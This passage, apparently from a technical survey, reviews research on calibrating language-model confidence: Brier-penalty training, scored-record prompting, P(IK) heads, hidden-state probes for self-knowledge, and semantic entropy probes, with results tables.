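The two rewards gave nearly the same accuracy on HotpotQA, 63.0% for correctness alone and 62.1% with the Brier penalty. After training on correctness alone, the model's ECE equalled its error rate and its AUROC was 0.50, as would be true of a model that always states 100% confidence.

On HotpotQA, the answer's token probability ranked answers slightly better than the trained confidence number did. The first model's output therefore already contained the information needed for ranking, and the trained number's main advantage there was its scale. On the other datasets, the trained number ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60, but its ECE was still high at 0.21.

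Training on mathematics gave weaker results. On mathematics, the stated confidence and the separate classifier both had an ECE of 0.10, but the stated confidence had a lower AUROC (0.67 against 0.78). On other subjects, the stated confidence had an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.60. A short round of supervised training on written analyses of uncertainty raised its AUROC on mathematics to 0.78, but reduced accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

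In the main experiment, the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving the number, but the improvement came mainly from the Brier penalty. The model trained with that penalty had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA even without the analysis, whereas adding the analysis to the model trained only for correctness reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. Weighting votes by the trained model's stated confidence also gave more accurate answers than a plain majority vote on average over the seven datasets, although Althoubi found no such gain in his tests.

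Reinforcement learning isn't the only way to apply a Brier penalty. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have the model write its answer, and then read the probabilities it gives to the numbers from 0 to 100 as its confidence. If cᵢ is the probability of the number i, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

Σ cᵢ (y − i/100)²

The loss is the Brier penalty averaged over the numbers the model might write. Its expected value is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right, such as 67 for an answer that is right two times in three. The loss applies to the confidence after the model has chosen its answer, so it doesn't directly reward a wrong answer.

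They trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which took four minutes on four graphics processors. The next table shows results before and after training, with simple averages over four other datasets (school mathematics, trivia, multi-step common sense and TruthfulQA):

| Model | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets ECE | Other datasets AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.568 → 0.658 |
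| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.598 → 0.678 |
| Ministral (8B) | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.522 → 0.654 |

Qwen remained badly calibrated even on the kind of question it was trained on. This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes where the loss is lowest but doesn't guarantee that a few minutes of training will get there. All three models got better at ranking answers by confidence on new datasets, but with AUROCs of about 0.65 to 0.68, many confident answers were still wrong. The Llama model kept most of its improvement when Li, Wu and colleagues asked for "high", "medium" or "low" instead of a number, so it hadn't merely learned which digits to write.

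### Scored answers in the prompt

A user who can't train a model can still show it a record of its past performance. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have a model answer 50 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and state its confidence in each answer. They score each answer with a logarithmic rule. With four options, a right answer at 90% confidence earns 55 points, a wrong one at 90% loses 87, and a wrong one at 99% loses 187. They then put the whole record, including running accuracy and a label such as "overconfident", at the start of the prompt for each new question, and end the prompt with an instruction to think step by step.

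They considered a symmetric rule, where a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses at the same confidence. This rule isn't proper, although they describe it as proper too. If the points at stake rise with confidence, the best policy for any answer more likely right than wrong is to claim as much confidence as the rule allows. The logarithmic rule they chose doesn't have this fault.

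All the test questions came from other datasets: MMLU-Pro (academic questions), TriviaQA and GSM8K (school mathematics). Averages over these three datasets and four models were:

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.635 | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Scored record | 0.626 | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step instruction | 0.778 | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both | 0.774 | 0.130 | 0.677 |

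Most of the full method's 58% reduction in ECE came from the instruction to think step by step, which works largely by making more answers correct. For example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 13% of the GSM8K problems without the full method and 82% with it. If the model's stated confidence had been 95% on every answer, that change in accuracy alone would have reduced its ECE from 0.82 to 0.13. The measured ECE fell from 0.833 to 0.106. The scored record reduced average ECE by about 0.03 or 0.04, with or without the instruction. This is a real but modest gain from a method that requires few resources, though adding the scored record to the instruction slightly worsened the ranking of answers.

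### What the number is based on

The number a model states as its confidence could be a report of the answer's token probability, the result of a separate internal estimate, or a guess based on how the question and answer look. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because an easy question tends to produce a probable answer, a confident internal state and familiar-looking text.

Lin and colleagues tested two of the explanations on GPT-3. If stated confidence only repeated token probabilities, the two should have done well on the same tasks, but on multiplication and division their performance was only modestly correlated across question types. To test for simple cues, Lin and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. It did clearly worse than stated confidence on multiplication and division, but had almost the same Brier score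 on questions with several right answers, so simple cues could explain some of the results.

"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" favours the explanation that GPT-3 already had an estimate of its own uncertainty and learned to express it. Fifty examples in the prompt gave nearly as good calibration as fine-tuning on thousands, and fifty seem too few to teach a new way of judging difficulty. The model also didn't depend on the meaning of confidence words. When it had to choose among five levels, names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than "low" and "high". A linear probe on GPT-3's representation of each question and answer could also partly predict correctness on the new tasks. But that representation came from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to judge similarity of meaning, so the probe result is indirect evidence about the model that stated the confidence.

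Stated confidence also isn't equivalent to P(True). In the study of questions about tables, stated confidence ranked the Gemini model's answers well, but P(True) hardly ranked them at all.

Good stated confidence doesn't require access to the answering model's internals. Li, Wu and colleagues trained their Llama model to state a confidence in answers written by GPT-4o. Averaged over the five datasets, Llama's ECE was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence, and its AUROC was 0.628, compared with 0.595, though most of the gain in AUROC came from one dataset. Llama had only the text and its own knowledge to go on, so a model that states a sensible confidence in its own answer may also be judging it as a reader would.

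Damani and colleagues tested whether their trained model's stated confidence was consistent. When the model analysed the same answer several times, its confidence usually changed little. They also added up its confidence in different answers when only one could be right. On HotpotQA the sums were close to 1, as they would be if the numbers came from one distribution over the possible answers. On other datasets the sums were often above 1, which suggests that on unfamiliar questions the model judges how plausible each answer is without comparing it with the alternatives. Davidson and colleagues found something similar when retrained models accepted both the old and the new version of a fact.

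## Trained heads that predict whether a model knows the answer

P(IK) can be computed from the question alone, so a system could use it to decide whether to answer, look something up first, or pass the question to a person. P(True) requires an answer to judge, and models usually state their confidence along with an answer.

### Training the head

Kadavath and colleagues considered two ways for a model to predict whether it could answer a question. In the first, the model wrote its confidence as a percentage, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They hoped this format would let examples in the prompt help on new kinds of question, but they saw no major gains in early experiments. They chose instead a trained head, which computes one logit from the hidden state at a token, separately from the next-token logits. The logistic function converts this logit to a probability.

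The main version used trivia questions from TriviaQA, in four steps:

1. Put ten solved examples before each question, to show the model the answer format, and sample 30 answers at temperature 1.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer.
3. Make one training example per answer. It contains the question, without the answer, and the label "know" if the answer was right or "don't know" if it was wrong.
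4. Compute the cross-entropy loss between the head's probability and the label at the last token of the question, and use it to update the head and the whole model.

A question that the model gets right 20 times out of 30 appears 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with "don't know". As in next-token training, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the head's probability matches the frequency of the "know" label, which here is the model's success rate of 2/3. The individual labels are noisy, so Kadavath and colleagues used a larger batch than normal, 7,680 examples per update.

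P(IK) differs from a probe because step 4 fine-tunes the model itself, while training a probe leaves the model frozen. If a probe works, the hidden states must already have contained the information in a form that a simple classifier could use. P(IK) training can change the hidden states, so a high AUROC shows that a model can learn to predict its successes, but not that it was already doing so. The labels also describe the model as it was before this fine-tuning.

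A model's success rate on a question can also overstate what it knows. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. About three-quarters of those numbers are composite, so the correct P(IK) for a model that picked one at random would be about 0.75, even if the model didn't know what "composite" means.

### Ranking transfers better than calibration

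Kadavath and colleagues trained one head on TriviaQA alone and another on four tasks: TriviaQA, arithmetic, LAMBADA (filling in a missing word) and writing Python functions. Neither head trained on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. The results for their 52-billion-parameter model were:

| Test set | AUROC, TriviaQA only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, TriviaQA only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
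| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

For both scores, a question counts as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right, so even a perfect estimate of the success rate would have a Brier score above zero. For example, an estimate of 0.67 for a question that counts as known adds a penalty of 0.11.

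The head trained on trivia was well calibrated on new trivia questions. Its ranking of questions by how likely the model was to know the answer was even more accurate for arithmetic than for trivia. But its probabilities on other tasks were often badly wrong, and mostly too low.

This difference makes sense because the head learns both which questions deserve higher scores and what success rate each score stands for, and the second is easier to disrupt. Suppose an unfamiliar format lowers the head's logit by 2 on every question. Two arithmetic questions with success rates of 0.9 and 0.5 would then get scores of 0.55 and 0.12. Both scores are far too low, but the order of the questions is the same, so AUROC doesn't change.

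The trivia head gave low scores to all the LAMBADA questions, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 0.5 every time. It also mostly failed to learn which of these questions were easier, with an AUROC of only 0.606, which a constant shift in its scores can't explain. Training on LAMBADA fixed both problems.

GSM8K is the best test of transfer in the table because neither head was trained on it. Training on more varied tasks raised AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752. Calibration also improved, though the scores went from mostly too low to too high. The Brier score of 0.121 is less impressive than it looks because low Brier scores are easy to get on problems that a model mostly fails. On a new task, a user would need to check P(IK) against some graded answers before treating it as a probability.

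### Articles and hints

P(IK) also rises when the prompt contains relevant information. The 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. When Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although the head had been trained only on questions without articles. Relevant articles also raised average P(IK) on TriviaQA, with a larger increase for short articles, in which the answer is presumably easier to find.

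A head that had only learned which topics are difficult wouldn't behave like this, but the trained head could still be using a simple cue, such as words that appear in both the article and the question.

An experiment with hints on GSM8K partly rules this out. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model part or all of a worked solution before it answered, and P(IK) generally rose as they revealed more. They also tried bad hints, which were the model's own failed solutions to the same problem. These share much of the problem's vocabulary and still partly misled the head, but P(IK) was lower with them than with good hints. Hints from a different problem reduced P(IK).

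### Frozen-model probes that use only the question

Gottesman and Geva (2024) later tested whether a model's hidden states already contain such an estimate without any fine-tuning. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, they trained probes that need only the name of an entity, such as Napoleon. They put the name in a short generic sentence and averaged the hidden states at the name's last token over three layers, about three-quarters of the way through the model. The probe, a linear function followed by the logistic function, estimated the share of questions about the entity that the model would answer correctly. They used 3,472 entities, with about five questions each.

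On new entities, the estimates had correlations of 0.58 to 0.68 with the accuracy of six models, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for the entity's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. This comparison overstates the probe's advantage, because a few entities have enormous numbers of views, which distort a correlation with raw counts. When Gottesman and Geva used a logarithmic measure of popularity to predict the accuracy of biographies by Vicuna 13B, its correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.66 for the probe. The gap was larger in their other comparisons.

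The probe also gives one score per entity. It might estimate that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly, but it can't predict whether the model can name the military academy he attended.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on whole questions, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took the hidden state at the end of each question, just before the model began its answer, and averaged these states separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. If w is the difference between the two averages and μ is their midpoint, the score of a new hidden state h is

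(h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

The score measures how far the state lies along the line from "wrong" to "right". It isn't a probability, so they evaluated only AUROC.

They compared it with two alternatives. One was the confidence each model stated when asked how likely it was to answer correctly. The other was a classifier that never used the model's hidden states. It took an embedding of the question, a vector from a separate OpenAI model that represents the text, and learned from graded answers which questions the target model gets right. Both the probe and the classifier trained only on TriviaQA. The average AUROCs over the six models were:

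| Test set | Probe on hidden state | Classifier on question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text classifier beat the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models, so a predictor without access to a model's internals can do very well if it has enough graded answers from that model. The probe transferred better to most of the other datasets. Like the trivia-trained P(IK) head, it did well on simple arithmetic and badly on GSM8K.

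Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about the model's competence that isn't in the question's text. The transfer results support this but don't prove it, because the two methods used different classifiers as well as different inputs. The probe used only the difference between two averages, while the text classifier fitted a logistic regression to 3,072 features. The probe may have transferred better partly because its simpler method was less able to overfit to TriviaQA. Applying the same difference of averages to the text embeddings would have separated the effect of the classifier from that of the inputs.

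Some of the probes also picked up cues specific to their training data. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained separate probes on the smaller datasets, most of the directions were nearly at right angles to one another, although the probes for cities and birth years were an exception. The probes therefore seem unlikely to have all found the same general direction for "I know this".

Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions without being told they could. The probe gave these questions lower scores than the ones the same models tried to answer and got wrong. Its training had treated both kinds as wrong, so the difference is decent evidence that the score tracks something like confidence.

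Programming gives a clearer label, since tests can check whether the code works. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 444 programming tasks, and the model solved 40% of them at the first attempt. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted which tasks the model would solve with an AUROC of 0.881. Predictions from prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657.

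Di Cicco checked how much of the probe's performance came from prompt length by fitting a linear regression of each of the hidden state's 2,560 numbers on prompt length and subtracting the prediction. A probe trained on what remained had an AUROC of 0.842, so prompt length explains little of the result. But he didn't test other explanations. The tasks came from easy, medium and hard tiers, and he didn't report how well the tier alone would predict success. The code also had to fit within 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly have predicted which tasks need long solutions.

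### How many labels and how much fine-tuning

Kadavath and colleagues graded 30 answers for every question and updated the whole model, which takes a lot of compute. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, found that a thousand graded examples were enough to outperform their baselines. They argue that prompting alone doesn't produce good calibration, and that training has to change the features the model computes, not only a classifier on top of them. To reduce the compute needed, they used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

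Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed no fine-tuning and few labels. Their probe worked fairly well after training on 160 graded questions, and training on 2,560 gave the same performance as training on all 48,540. This doesn't really contradict Kapoor and colleagues, who wanted calibrated estimates and trained on correct and incorrect answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues wanted only to rank questions, which requires less training.

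Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *HARISSA*, a system that decides when a small model should reason for longer and when it should hand a question to a person. They used LoRA to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model to predict its correctness both at the end of the prompt and at the end of its answer. They then fitted probes at both points, with and without this fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC of the question-only probe by at most 0.04 on three tasks, and raised the AUROC of the finished-answer probe by 0.06 to 0.12. It changed the model's own accuracy by at most 1.7 points. So when predicting from the question alone, a probe on a frozen model may do almost as well as one on a fine-tuned model.

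Even a weak question-only score can save computation. On a server with four sizes of the same model, HARISSA used this score to skip sizes that would probably fail. Without this step, its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was 6.3 points lower at similar speed. But with a single 4-billion-parameter model, the score wasn't good enough on the medical questions to justify skipping a quick direct answer, so the system always generated one and then checked it.

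### Self-knowledge or difficulty

A question may be hard for nearly every model, so a head could predict success well by learning only this general difficulty, rather than what its particular model knows. The distinction may not matter much for deciding when to abstain, but it matters for the claim that a model knows what it knows, and for questions that are easy for one model and hard for another.

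A high AUROC is weak evidence that a head has learned what a particular model knows, because a head that has learned only which questions are generally difficult can also score well. Suppose models A and B each answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 400, both are wrong on 400, only A is right on 100, and only B is right on the other 100. A predictor that scores questions only by general difficulty gives the first group a high score, the second a low score, and the remaining 200 a score in between. Its AUROC is 0.98 for either model, so perfectly predicting which questions a particular model gets right would add only 0.02.

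Kadavath and colleagues therefore looked at questions on which two models disagreed. Both models had 12 billion parameters and the same architecture. Model A's pretraining data repeated a high-quality dataset four times, while model B's mixed one copy of it with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They trained each model to predict its own success on TriviaQA. In the test set, A alone was right on 650 questions and B alone on 826. The average P(IK) values were:

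| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's P(IK) | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| B's P(IK) | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) scores to the questions that it got right itself, by 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B. This is evidence of model-specific information, but the effect is small, and each model's average P(IK) was below 0.5 even on the questions that only it could answer.

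They also trained each model to predict the other's success. This is a better test because a head in model B can learn from model A's graded answers without access to A's hidden states.

| | AUROC for A's success | AUROC for B's success |
|---|---|---|
| Head in model A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| Head in model B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

Model B predicted A's success as well as A did, while A was worse than B at predicting B's. One way to read this is that B was slightly better at the task in general. To separate that from self-knowledge, we can average the two cases where a model predicts itself and subtract the average of the two where it predicts the other:

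(0.8633 + 0.8717)/2 − (0.8460 + 0.8631)/2 = 0.013

Any general advantage of one model cancels out, leaving an own-model advantage of about 0.013. Kadavath and colleagues call the results mixed but encouraging. An advantage this small could be noise, since there is only one reported score per combination and no error bars. Either way, most of what the heads learned about one model's success could also be learned from the other model.

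### Predicting another model's success

Kapoor and colleagues also found that many models can estimate other models' uncertainty, not just their own. This agrees with the earlier result that a Llama model trained by Li, Wu and colleagues gave better-calibrated confidence estimates for GPT-4o's answers than GPT-4o itself did.

Alkiek and colleagues, by contrast, found that the question-only probe predicted the Qwen model's success better than ModernBERT, a small text classifier they trained to predict it from the question's text. On MedQA, the classifier's AUROC was 0.53, almost chance, compared with 0.63 for the probe. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the classifier scored 0.74 and the probe 0.81. They suggest that the difficulty of a reasoning question can be judged from its text, while success on a medical question depends on whether the model knows a particular fact.

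This is plausible, but ModernBERT is a weak baseline. It is much smaller than the Qwen model and probably encodes far less medical knowledge, so it may fail to recognise that a disease is obscure when any larger model would. The gap of 0.07 to 0.10 therefore combines any information the Qwen model has about its own knowledge with its better general understanding of the text. Kadavath and colleagues' crossed experiment largely avoids this problem by using two models of the same size.

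Another weakness of the BBH comparison is that it covers 16 kinds of problem, so a classifier could score well above chance just by recognising the kind. A fairer test of self-knowledge would compare questions of the same kind.

### Two answers to the same question

A model can get the same question right in one run and wrong in another, and the question's difficulty can't explain the difference. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used this fact to test Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The questions were short logic puzzles with the answer True, False or Unknown.

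Unlike the question-only probes, this one also used hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning. Without those states, both answers would get the same score. Kirin excluded responses that stated an answer within those 48 tokens.

In a first set of puzzles, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the 48 tokens. This comparison did not account for difficulty, which weakens it as evidence. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, Kirin added simple facts about each puzzle to the token probabilities, such as the number of steps in its proof and which option was correct. This baseline reached 0.681, almost the same as the 0.683 from the hidden states. Using both gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.006 to 0.109.

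He then took pairs of answers to the same puzzle, one right and one wrong. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of the 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline, so the hidden states contained information besides the puzzle's difficulty.

But a simple classifier based on the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs, so the signal was available to an outside reader. The probe's accuracy also depended on which response committed to an answer first. Over all 237 pairs in the second set, it chose correctly 76% of the time when the wrong response committed first and 52% of the time otherwise. The probe may have detected that the model was rushing, which helps predict errors but doesn't show whether the model knows the subject.

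The result is also narrow, since the figure was 53% on GSM8K and 57% for another version of the model, neither clearly different from chance. This is a single-author preprint, but Kirin is unusually careful about rival explanations and doesn't claim that the model uses what the probe detects.

### What a test of self-knowledge must control for

Privileged self-knowledge would be information about a model's success that its own internals provide and that an outside predictor couldn't get from the same evidence. A test for it has to train the outside predictor on the same questions and graded answers as the model's head. Otherwise the head may predict better only because it was trained on the model's record. For example, anyone who has seen enough of a model's graded answers could learn that it does badly on questions about Olympic medals. If the head uses part of a response, the outside predictor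 should get that part too, as in Kirin's comparison.

The outside predictor also needs to be about as capable as the model and trained by the same method. Swapping the roles of two similar models, as Kadavath and colleagues did, is the best way to arrange this. Their experiment should be repeated with several training runs, more models and datasets other than trivia, with separate results for questions on which the models disagree. Easy questions that both models know and hard ones that neither knows make any predictor look good and self-knowledge nearly impossible to detect.

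Prompt length, topic, question format and the popularity of the people mentioned can all predict whether a model answers correctly, so each needs its own control. Di Cicco removed the effect of length, but that leaves the other cues. Testing on a different dataset helps, because a cue that works for trivia may not work for arithmetic. However, a head that relies on general difficulty can transfer as well as one that relies on the model's self-knowledge.

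Another approach is to change the model and keep the questions fixed, so that their difficulty for other models stays the same. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia passages about 20 entities, one entity at a time, then applied a probe trained beforehand. Accuracy on questions about those entities rose by 0.16 on average, and the probe's score rose by 0.18. This is hard to explain if the probe measured only popularity or general difficulty, though the probe might have responded to the model's greater familiarity with the name rather than to its knowledge of the facts.

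Fine-tuning also made the model worse on questions about other entities, but the probe's scores for those entities stayed about the same. Gottesman and Geva examined 85 such cases, in which accuracy had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24. They recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy by copying the entity's hidden states from an earlier layer to a point near the end of the model, bypassing most of the later layers. The model still stored the facts but no longer produced them, so the probe correctly measured its stored knowledge but overestimated its accuracy.

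## Cheaper estimates of semantic entropy

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) estimate that semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. They train a probe to predict the entropy from one hidden state, so there is no need to sample multiple answers once the probe is in use. Other researchers still sample answers but need fewer of them because they use a better statistical estimate.

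### Training a probe on entropy labels

Kossen and colleagues build a semantic entropy probe in four steps:

1. Have the model answer each training question once with greedy decoding, and record a hidden state.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute the count-based semantic entropy.
3. Choose a threshold and label each question "high" or "low".
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the hidden state.

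For a new question, the probe converts one hidden state into a probability that the entropy is high. Training the probe doesn't require the right answers, so any suitable set of questions can be used.

The threshold is the one that makes the two groups as uniform as possible. If Hⱼ is the entropy of question j, it minimises

Σ (Hⱼ − mean of low group)² over the low group + Σ (Hⱼ − mean of high group)² over the high group

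Suppose four questions have entropies of 0, 0.33, 1.61 and 2.30. Splitting them in the middle gives a total squared deviation from the group means of 0.29, while splitting off only the first gives 2.00 and splitting off only the last gives 1.45. The middle split has the smallest total, so the threshold falls between 0.33 and 1.61. Choosing the threshold to put equal numbers of questions in each group worked slightly less well.

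The hidden state can come from the last token of the prompt, before the model generates an answer, or from the end of the answer. Reading it before the answer, as the P(IK) head does, takes even less compute.

### How much of the entropy the probes recover

The experiments used TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ-Open. Llama 2 (7B and 70B), Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini gave short answers of about 15 characters, and Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B gave full sentences of about 100 characters.

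For short answers, the probes separated high-entropy from low-entropy questions with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, and later layers generally worked better. Probes that read the model's state before the answer did only slightly worse. For sentence-length answers, the best layers were more often the middle ones. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mostly represent the next token, which in a sentence often has more to do with grammar than with the answer.

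Some of the highest scores were on BioASQ, which contains many yes-or-no questions. These tend to have low entropy because they have few possible answers, so a probe can do well just by recognising the type of question. Kossen and colleagues think this explains why even probes on early layers of Llama 2 7B scored highly there.

A better test kept the questions the same and added a passage containing the answer. Llama 2 7B's average semantic entropy on TriviaQA fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's scores fell too, although it had been trained without passages. The probe was therefore not just recognising hard questions.

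### Predicting errors on familiar and new tasks

Kossen and colleagues then used the same probes to predict wrong answers, and compared them with accuracy probes trained on equal numbers of examples. On familiar tasks, the two kinds of probe performed about equally, even though the semantic entropy probes were trained without correctness labels. Average differences in AUROC ranged from −0.020 to +0.028 depending on the model.

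The entropy probes did better than the other kind on new tasks, where each probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the others. Their advantage in AUROC on short answers was 0.105 for Mistral 7B, 0.099 for Phi-3 Mini, 0.077 for Llama 2 7B and 0.079 for Llama 2 70B. On sentence-length answers, it was 0.022 for Llama 2 70B and 0.062 for Llama 3 70B. Full semantic entropy still performed better than both kinds of probe.

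The way answers were graded may explain part of the advantage over accuracy probes. Kossen and colleagues graded short answers by how many words they shared with the reference answer, and used GPT-4 or GPT-4o to grade sentence-length answers. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, found that accuracy probes work better when a language model grades the training answers than when a word-matching rule does. Noisy labels from word matching would have hurt the accuracy probes on short answers, where they lost by the most.

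### Why entropy labels might transfer better

Kossen and colleagues' explanation is that semantic entropy is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world. Suppose a model is equally sure that Paris is the capital of France and that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Its hidden states may be similar in both cases. An entropy probe gives both answers the same label, but an accuracy probe has to label one right and the other wrong. The accuracy probe can do this only by using something specific to the training questions, which may not help on others.

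As evidence, they point out that their probes predicted entropy more accurately than accuracy probes predicted correctness. This shows that entropy is easier to predict from the hidden states on familiar tasks, but a probe trained on an easy target may not transfer well, as the yes-or-no questions in BioASQ illustrate. An entropy label also summarises ten answers, while a correctness label grades only one. Training a third probe to predict the share of those ten answers that were right would help to show whether the advantage comes from averaging or from using a target that doesn't depend on whether the answers are true.

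They also suggest that accuracy probes learn which subjects in the training set are difficult. This is compatible with the first explanation, and later work shows that accuracy probes transfer badly. For example, *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, a 2026 paper on attention patterns, reports that probes on hidden states lost 0.299 in AUROC outside their training domain.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes on correctness and measured how well they ranked answers for rejection, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 on familiar data, 0.46 when trained on a range of other datasets, and 0.26 to 0.35 when the training data differed more from the test data. The probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.57 throughout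 and needs no training, so it is a baseline that a probe for unfamiliar questions should beat.

Stacey and colleagues' results suggest that the accuracy probes of 2024 could have been stronger. When they trained probes on different tasks from the ones they tested on, probes that averaged the hidden states over the whole answer scored 0.25, compared with 0.09 for probes that used only the last token. Kossen and colleagues' probes read a single token. Stacey and colleagues didn't test entropy labels, but averaging might help entropy probes too, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between entropy and accuracy probes would remain.

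In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) come closest to repeating the original comparison. They grouped a model's sampled answers by meaning, presented the groups to the model as multiple-choice options along with "None of the above", and used the probability of an option as the confidence in that answer. They trained probes to predict this confidence on TriviaQA and tested them on Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open. A probe trained on the raw confidence matched an accuracy probe on TriviaQA, and on Natural Questions it did substantially better than both the accuracy probe and a semantic entropy probe.

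This supports the broader idea that labels taken from the model transfer better than correctness labels, but not that entropy is the best such label. The comparison uses the Brier score, which is unfair to the entropy probe because the probe outputs the probability of high entropy rather than of an error. It also tests only one transfer, between two sets of factual questions. The 2024 experiments therefore remain the main evidence that entropy labels transfer better.

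### Confident mistakes

A semantic entropy probe can't be expected to detect errors that a model repeats across samples, because their low entropy gives them the same training label as consistently correct answers. A probe that predicts semantic entropy more accurately is more likely to miss these errors.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Entropy averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, and it separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on hidden states. The test used five samples at a temperature of 0.7, which would have hidden some disagreement, but even an estimate that matched these entropies exactly would have detected errors poorly.

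Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, compared the signals on four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Both kinds of probe read the hidden state before the answer, and trained and tested on the same dataset. The average AUROCs were:

| Signal | TriviaQA | BioASQ | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
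| Semantic entropy probe | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| Accuracy probe | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |

The accuracy probe clearly outperformed the entropy probe on two datasets and matched it on the third, so these results are less favourable to entropy labels on familiar tasks than the 2024 results. However, each test set had only 150 questions, and the ranking of the probes varied between models.

For the Qwen3 model on TriviaQA, the accuracy probe beat full semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.888 against 0.844. Many of the model's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of exactly zero, but the accuracy probe gave them different scores. Phillips and colleagues recommend combining the signals. Adding the accuracy probe to full semantic entropy raised the average AUROC across the four models on TriviaQA but lowered it slightly on the other two datasets. Combining the two probes, which needs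 no sampling, gave AUROCs of 0.82, 0.73 and 0.66 on the three datasets, at least as good as either probe alone.

Entropy labels, like semantic entropy itself, are the same for every answer to a question, so training on them does not teach a probe to distinguish the wrong answers about sotorasib from the right ones. An accuracy probe that reads the end of the answer can learn to do this.

The usual argument for entropy labels is that they avoid the expense of grading answers for correctness. However, they take more computation. Kossen and colleagues sampled 20,000 answers to label 2,000 short-answer examples. A user also may not need many correctness labels, since Srey and colleagues found that accuracy probes worked reasonably well with 128 to 256 graded examples and improved only modestly after that. An accuracy probe is the better choice when a few hundred graded answers are available for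 the kind of question the system will be asked. Entropy labels make more sense when there are no reference answers or nobody knows what users will ask.

### Estimating entropy from fewer samples

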